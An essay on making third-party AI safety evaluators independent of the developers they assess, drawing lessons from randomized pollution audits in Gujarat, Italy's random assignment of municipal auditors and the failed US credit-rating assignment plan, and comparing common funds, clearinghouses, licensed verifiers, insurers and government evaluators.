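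Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants with the new rules than at the others. So the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the cuts came from the worst polluters.

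This pattern makes sense given how the pollution board punished violations. It seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. Honest reports reduced pollution where the board was ready to act on them. An honest report on an AI model may achieve much less if no authority can require the developer to act on it.

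### Which change mattered

Every plant in the new system received all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, a randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient despite the repeat checks. And random assignment won't help if the fee is too low to pay for the work.

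Two findings hint at the separate effects, though neither comes from random assignment. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors also became more accurate at ordinary plants after a recent repeat check, probably because they realised those plants might be checked too.

An Italian reform provides better evidence about the choice of auditor. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) studied 5,603 municipalities, which must have their budgets reviewed by professional auditors. Local politicians chose these auditors until late 2012, when Italy began assigning them by random draw as each sitting auditor's three-year term ended. Because the terms ended at different times, some towns switched years before others for reasons unrelated to their finances. The auditors' duties and the national limits on their pay stayed the same.

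Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited, and 57% of appointments were for a second term. Both figures fell to about 1%. Towns with randomly chosen auditors increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mostly by collecting more property tax. The effects were larger in towns where the last auditor chosen under the old system had been in a first term and could still hope for reappointment.

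These auditors advised the towns they monitored both before and after the reform. Someone who both advises and monitors a client can therefore produce better results when the client doesn't choose them. But the law makes advice part of the auditor's job, so an auditor can't earn more by selling a town extra services. Vannutelli measured towns' finances, which are only indirect evidence of whether auditors became more honest.

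Gujarat has since extended random assignment to the whole state. Under the 2015 reform, software assigns the auditor, leaving auditors and regulators no discretion, and industries pay a fixed cost for the audit, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. (The researchers who ran the experiment belong to J-PAL, a research network.) In both places, the audited party can still provide the money as long as it can't decide who gets it. I therefore think it is more important to change who can choose and dismiss the evaluator than to change who pays.

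Neither study tested a ban on selling other services, but Duflo and colleagues warn that side payments could undermine a fixed audit fee. In AI, a generous software contract could have the same effect without breaking the law.

### From a chimney to a chatbot

A second inspector can check a pollution auditor's reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same chimney with the same equipment. The pollution level may have changed between the two measurements, but over many visits these differences should cancel out, so a consistent gap between the auditor's readings and the inspector's reveals a dishonest auditor. Much of an AI assessment can't be checked this way because it doesn't rest on a measurement that someone else can repeat. If Tarnside concludes that Osier's safeguards are adequate and another evaluator disagrees, both may have reported their honest opinions.

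Paying for accuracy is even harder. A bonus for matching the second evaluator would encourage Tarnside to predict what that evaluator would say, and a vendor could lose the bonus by finding a fault everyone else had missed.

Some parts of the work are easier to check. A second team can rerun Tarnside's test on a saved copy of the model, mark a random fifth of the answers again, or plant known faults and see how many Tarnside finds. These checks would catch invented results and careless marking, but would be less useful for judging whether Tarnside had asked the right questions.

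AI evaluators also have more to learn about each client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. Longer assignments would suit AI developers with complicated internal systems. The Italian evidence supports this suggestion. In a newer abstract, Vannutelli reports that the reform had larger effects when auditors had more expertise, and that there may be a trade-off between avoiding bias and keeping useful information.

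The main proposals for AI differ in how much control they take away from the developer:

| Proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Could the evaluator still sell the developer tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | Yes, unless the fund forbids it |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers, through fees | Possibly, but the clearinghouse could assign another vendor |
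| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer | The developer | It depends on the licence |
| Insurance | The insurer, or the developer with its approval | The developer, directly or through its premiums | Yes, but the insurer has a reason to object |
| Government evaluators | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Civil servants couldn't, but contractors might |

### A common fund

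Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading developers each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. When they proposed this in 2025, that was between $10 million and $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and move each one to a different developer after a set period.

This would remove much of the pressure on Tarnside. In the earlier example, an honest report had an expected cost of $6 million because Osier might leave, while softening the report had an expected cost of $3 million. If Osier can't take the assessments away, the $6 million cost disappears, and an honest report costs Tarnside less than a softened one.

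But suppose Osier also buys Tarnside's testing tool, which is as profitable as the assessments. Osier can still cancel that contract, so even with the fund paying for the assessment, an honest report again costs Tarnside an expected $6 million, and Tarnside does better by softening it.

The qualifications that Koivula and Tlaie suggest for assessors include good internal security and experience of attacking models to find their weaknesses, but not a ban on other sales to the developer. The fund could easily add one, perhaps modelled on the 12-month periods in the Digital Services Act.

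The more serious worry is that the developers could control the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, to provide the initial funding. If five developers each contribute $30 million and one threatens to leave after a harsh report, the fund could lose a fifth of its income, so it would depend on that developer much as Tarnside depended on Osier.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and that assessors have a protected way to report interference. This would help with everyday pressure but wouldn't stop a contributor from leaving. Binding commitments for several years would guard against that better, and a compulsory levy would be better still.

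### A clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system, and the government would oversee the audit firms directly. The proposal compares this with company accounts, which must be audited by firms under a government-supervised board. But the clearinghouse would go considerably further, because a listed company still chooses its own accounting firm.

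A body that assigns all the evaluators could handle tool sales more flexibly than a ban. If it knew that Tarnside sold Osier a monitoring system, it could assign Tarnside to another developer and assign Osier a vendor with no such contract. Tarnside could keep selling its product and still work as an auditor. For this to work, vendors would have to disclose their customers, including those of their parent and sister companies.

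Tarnside might still go easy on a developer that could become a customer next year. To keep Tarnside from using audits to win customers, the clearinghouse would need to bar evaluators from selling to a developer soon after auditing it.

The Federation prefers a clearinghouse partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. That is a reason to use private auditors, but an administration could also pressure the officials who oversee the clearinghouse to assign a friendly auditor to a company it favoured, or a hostile one to a company it disliked. A public lottery among qualified vendors would make this harder, and Gujarat's software suggests that such a lottery is practical.

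Because the fees are opt-in, a developer that expects a bad result can stay out, or leave after getting one. To attract and keep developers, membership would have to offer something valuable, such as access to government contracts. Even then, the least careful developers might be the last to join.

### Why the United States never assigned credit ratings

Congress came close to setting up a similar system after the 2008 financial crisis. On 13 May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Amendment Ending Credit Rating Conflicts of Interests Passes Senate*, 2010). A new board would have chosen the agency that gave a new financial product its first rating, so banks could no longer have shopped around for it. The board could have chosen at random or, as MinnPost (2010) reported, by a partly random formula that gave weight to past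 performance.

One critic of the amendment, quoted in ThinkAdvisor (2010), argued that rating agencies would have less reason to compete and improve their methods, that their opinions would become more alike, and that investors would mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. ProgramBusiness' *Senate Approves Provision that Curbs Rating Agencies* reports that Chris Dodd, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, also opposed the amendment because he feared unintended consequences.

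House and Senate negotiators replaced the plan with a two-year study. Franken told the Star Tribune that the new wording still meant "definite action will be taken". The final law, which appears in the US Code as *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2020), was weaker than that. It required the SEC to introduce the Senate's system after the study unless the SEC decided that an alternative would serve investors better. But the law also let the SEC judge what was "necessary or appropriate", and it set no deadline for a decision.

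The SEC delivered its study in December 2012. Its staff wanted more research, and most companies in the market for these securities opposed assignment, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). The law firm Orrick summarised the report's three options: assign the agencies, improve an existing SEC programme, or pay agencies differently. The report recommended a roundtable, which took place in May 2013. The SEC never introduced the assignment system.

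The plan therefore failed without being tried, so its history provides little evidence about whether assigned ratings would have been more accurate. It does show how an industry can outlast a reform if the law leaves the final decision to a regulator with no deadline. Italy's reform took effect but was partly reversed in 2019, when larger municipalities regained the power to choose the head of their audit committees.

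Some of the objections also apply to AI. If a clearinghouse prefers vendors that use its favourite methods, they may all miss the same faults. It could reduce this problem by accrediting vendors with different methods. A hospital could also mistake an assigned audit for a government guarantee, which is harder to fix because people will trust an official process more.

The SEC's second option deserves more attention in AI than it has received. The SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* describes how the existing programme encouraged agencies to rate securities they had not been hired to rate. A developer could likewise be required to give a second evaluator the same access as the first. The developer would still choose and pay Tarnside, but Tarnside would know that another evaluator might publish a different conclusion.

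### Licensed verifiers

The proposals with the most political support would still let developers choose their evaluator. The government would set safety goals and license IVOs, the verification bodies in the recent state laws, and the IVOs would compete for developers' business. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed this idea under the name "regulatory markets". Fathom, a non-profit, has written model legislation for this system. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version in which developers opt in to gain public trust and more legal certainty.

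Supporters of private verifiers argue that these specialists understand the technology better than officials do, and that competition gives them a reason to keep improving their tests. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers. The verifiers would compete for the approval of the companies they assess, and that competition can reward leniency as well as skill.

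Gujarat's old system was quite similar, and competition there pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly. AI licensing need not turn out as badly. Gujarat's board barely examined the reports it received, whereas a licensing body that regularly repeated some of each verifier's tests would make leniency much riskier.

The licence could also forbid verifiers from selling tools to the developers they assess, but this would disrupt many existing businesses. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies whose systems they might assess, and that the field has no shared definition of a conflict of interest. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator was "nearly impossible" for now.

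A narrow ban would still leave most of the market open to vendors. Tarnside could sell its tool to Osier and verify one of Osier's rivals, as long as it had no similar contract with that rival. The licensing body would have to watch for pairs of vendors that agree to approve each other's customers.

Verifiers and developers may try to influence the licensing body as well, because they will follow its work more closely than the public does. Established verifiers could support expensive entry requirements that keep out new competitors. Publishing the reasons for each licensing decision would help outsiders notice such influence, but the body would still need staff who could tell whether a requirement is necessary or mainly protects established verifiers.

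### Insurers

An insurer has a financial reason to want an accurate assessment, because it pays if something goes wrong. Koivula and Tlaie recount an early example, in which more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association became the first TÜV, one of a group of organisations that now inspect cars, medical devices and much else.

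AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance for AI developers, so that insurers would risk their own money on their judgement of a developer's safety. Insurers can also have reason to consider risks that their customers ignore. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance, where a homeowner may ignore the risk that a fire will spread next door, but a company that insures the whole street has to consider it.

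An insurer would want to know that Tarnside sells Osier a monitoring tool, because a lenient assessment could cost the insurer money. It might still accept Tarnside's report, since a good tool reduces the risk and Tarnside knows how Osier uses it. That decision would be reasonable for an insurer that could examine the details, but less helpful to a hospital that saw only the result.

Insurers also want to keep their clients. Suppose a strict audit of Osier would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim from 1% to 0.5%, saving the insurer an expected $5 million a year. If insisting on the audit would put $1 million of expected profit at risk because Osier might switch insurers, the insurer should still insist. But if the policy pays at most $100 million, the expected saving is only $500,000, and the insurer would do better not to insist.

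Private insurance is therefore a weaker safeguard against the largest disasters, whose cost could far exceed any policy or even bankrupt the insurer. Trout (2024) proposes a government insurance programme for such cases. Developers would have to join and pay a fee for each large training run according to its estimated risk. Trout suggests basing the fee on the run's effective computing power. That measure is hard to manipulate through a friendly evaluator, but careful and careless developers would pay the same fee for similar runs.

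Developers could also insure one another, as many large American law firms do. Each company would then lose money if a rival caused a disaster, so it would have a reason to monitor its rivals (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Developers would be very knowledgeable inspectors, but they might also learn one another's secrets and agree to keep embarrassing findings private.

So far, insurers have shown more interest in avoiding AI risks than in inspecting them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked for official permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers can't see how customers use AI or whether customers' claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years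 to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' precautions.

This makes insurance a poor substitute for evaluation in the near future. Insurers need reliable evaluators before they can set sensible prices, and they would probably hire the same vendors that developers use now. They could still improve those vendors' incentives, because an insurer that lost money on a vendor's careless report would have good reason not to hire that vendor again.

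### Government evaluators

Officials who test models themselves don't sell tools to developers or depend on renewal fees. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched a programme that tests AI models on data their developers can't see. But participation is voluntary, and the first three tasks concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety rather than how a company controls its most capable models.

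A government that pays for evaluations is limited by its budget. Skilled evaluators are expensive, AI companies can usually pay them more than the government can, and large tests need a lot of computing power. A legislature can also cut the budget when other needs seem more urgent. A levy on developers would provide steadier funding, and it would give them little power over the evaluators as long as developers couldn't refuse to pay or choose a different evaluator.

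Governments could save money by leaving most tests to private vendors, then repeating a sample of those tests and investigating any differences in the results. Officials would still have to check the vendors' other clients. Hiring more permanent staff would reduce that need but cost more.

### Scarce evaluators and slow access

A shortage of skilled evaluators could defeat any of these plans. The people Fathom interviewed say that a large company looking for an AI evaluation calls one of a handful of well-known evaluators. If eight vendors are qualified to assess Osier and five of them sell it something, a lottery can draw from only three. If two of those are busy, only one vendor is left and there is nothing to draw lots for.

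Steady, independent funding could attract more vendors. When Italy began its random draws, almost 14,000 new auditors joined the list and made up about 60% of it. They had never audited a municipality but had as much general accounting experience as the others. The supply of AI evaluators can't grow as quickly, because AI has no equivalent of the more than 150,000 registered accountants Italy already had. Still, a university group or small company might enter the market if it didn't need contacts at OpenAI.

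The plans could also let specialist firms stay in business by allowing them to support developers they don't audit. A regulator could start by randomly assigning evaluators for the most important assessments and letting developers choose their own for routine ones. If too few vendors were free of conflicts, it could pair one that had a conflict with one that didn't. This would cost more than a single assessment but would use knowledge that might be wasted under a strict ban on vendors with conflicts.

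Developers may reasonably object that unfamiliar evaluators will slow them down, since a new evaluator needs security checks, legal agreements and time to learn the company's systems. Even when OpenAI chose its own embedded assessors, about nine weeks passed between Sam Altman's promise and the announcement of the agreements. A clearinghouse could reduce the delay by checking vendors in advance, using standard contracts and assigning each vendor to a developer for two or three years.

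Having someone else choose the evaluator doesn't guarantee that the developer will cooperate, however. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice must give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). An assigned evaluator would need a similar right, and someone would have to enforce it. In Gujarat, the state could close a plant that failed to submit an audit and cut off its water and electricity. Roughly 30% of the plants in the experiment still submitted no audit in a given year, though some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them.
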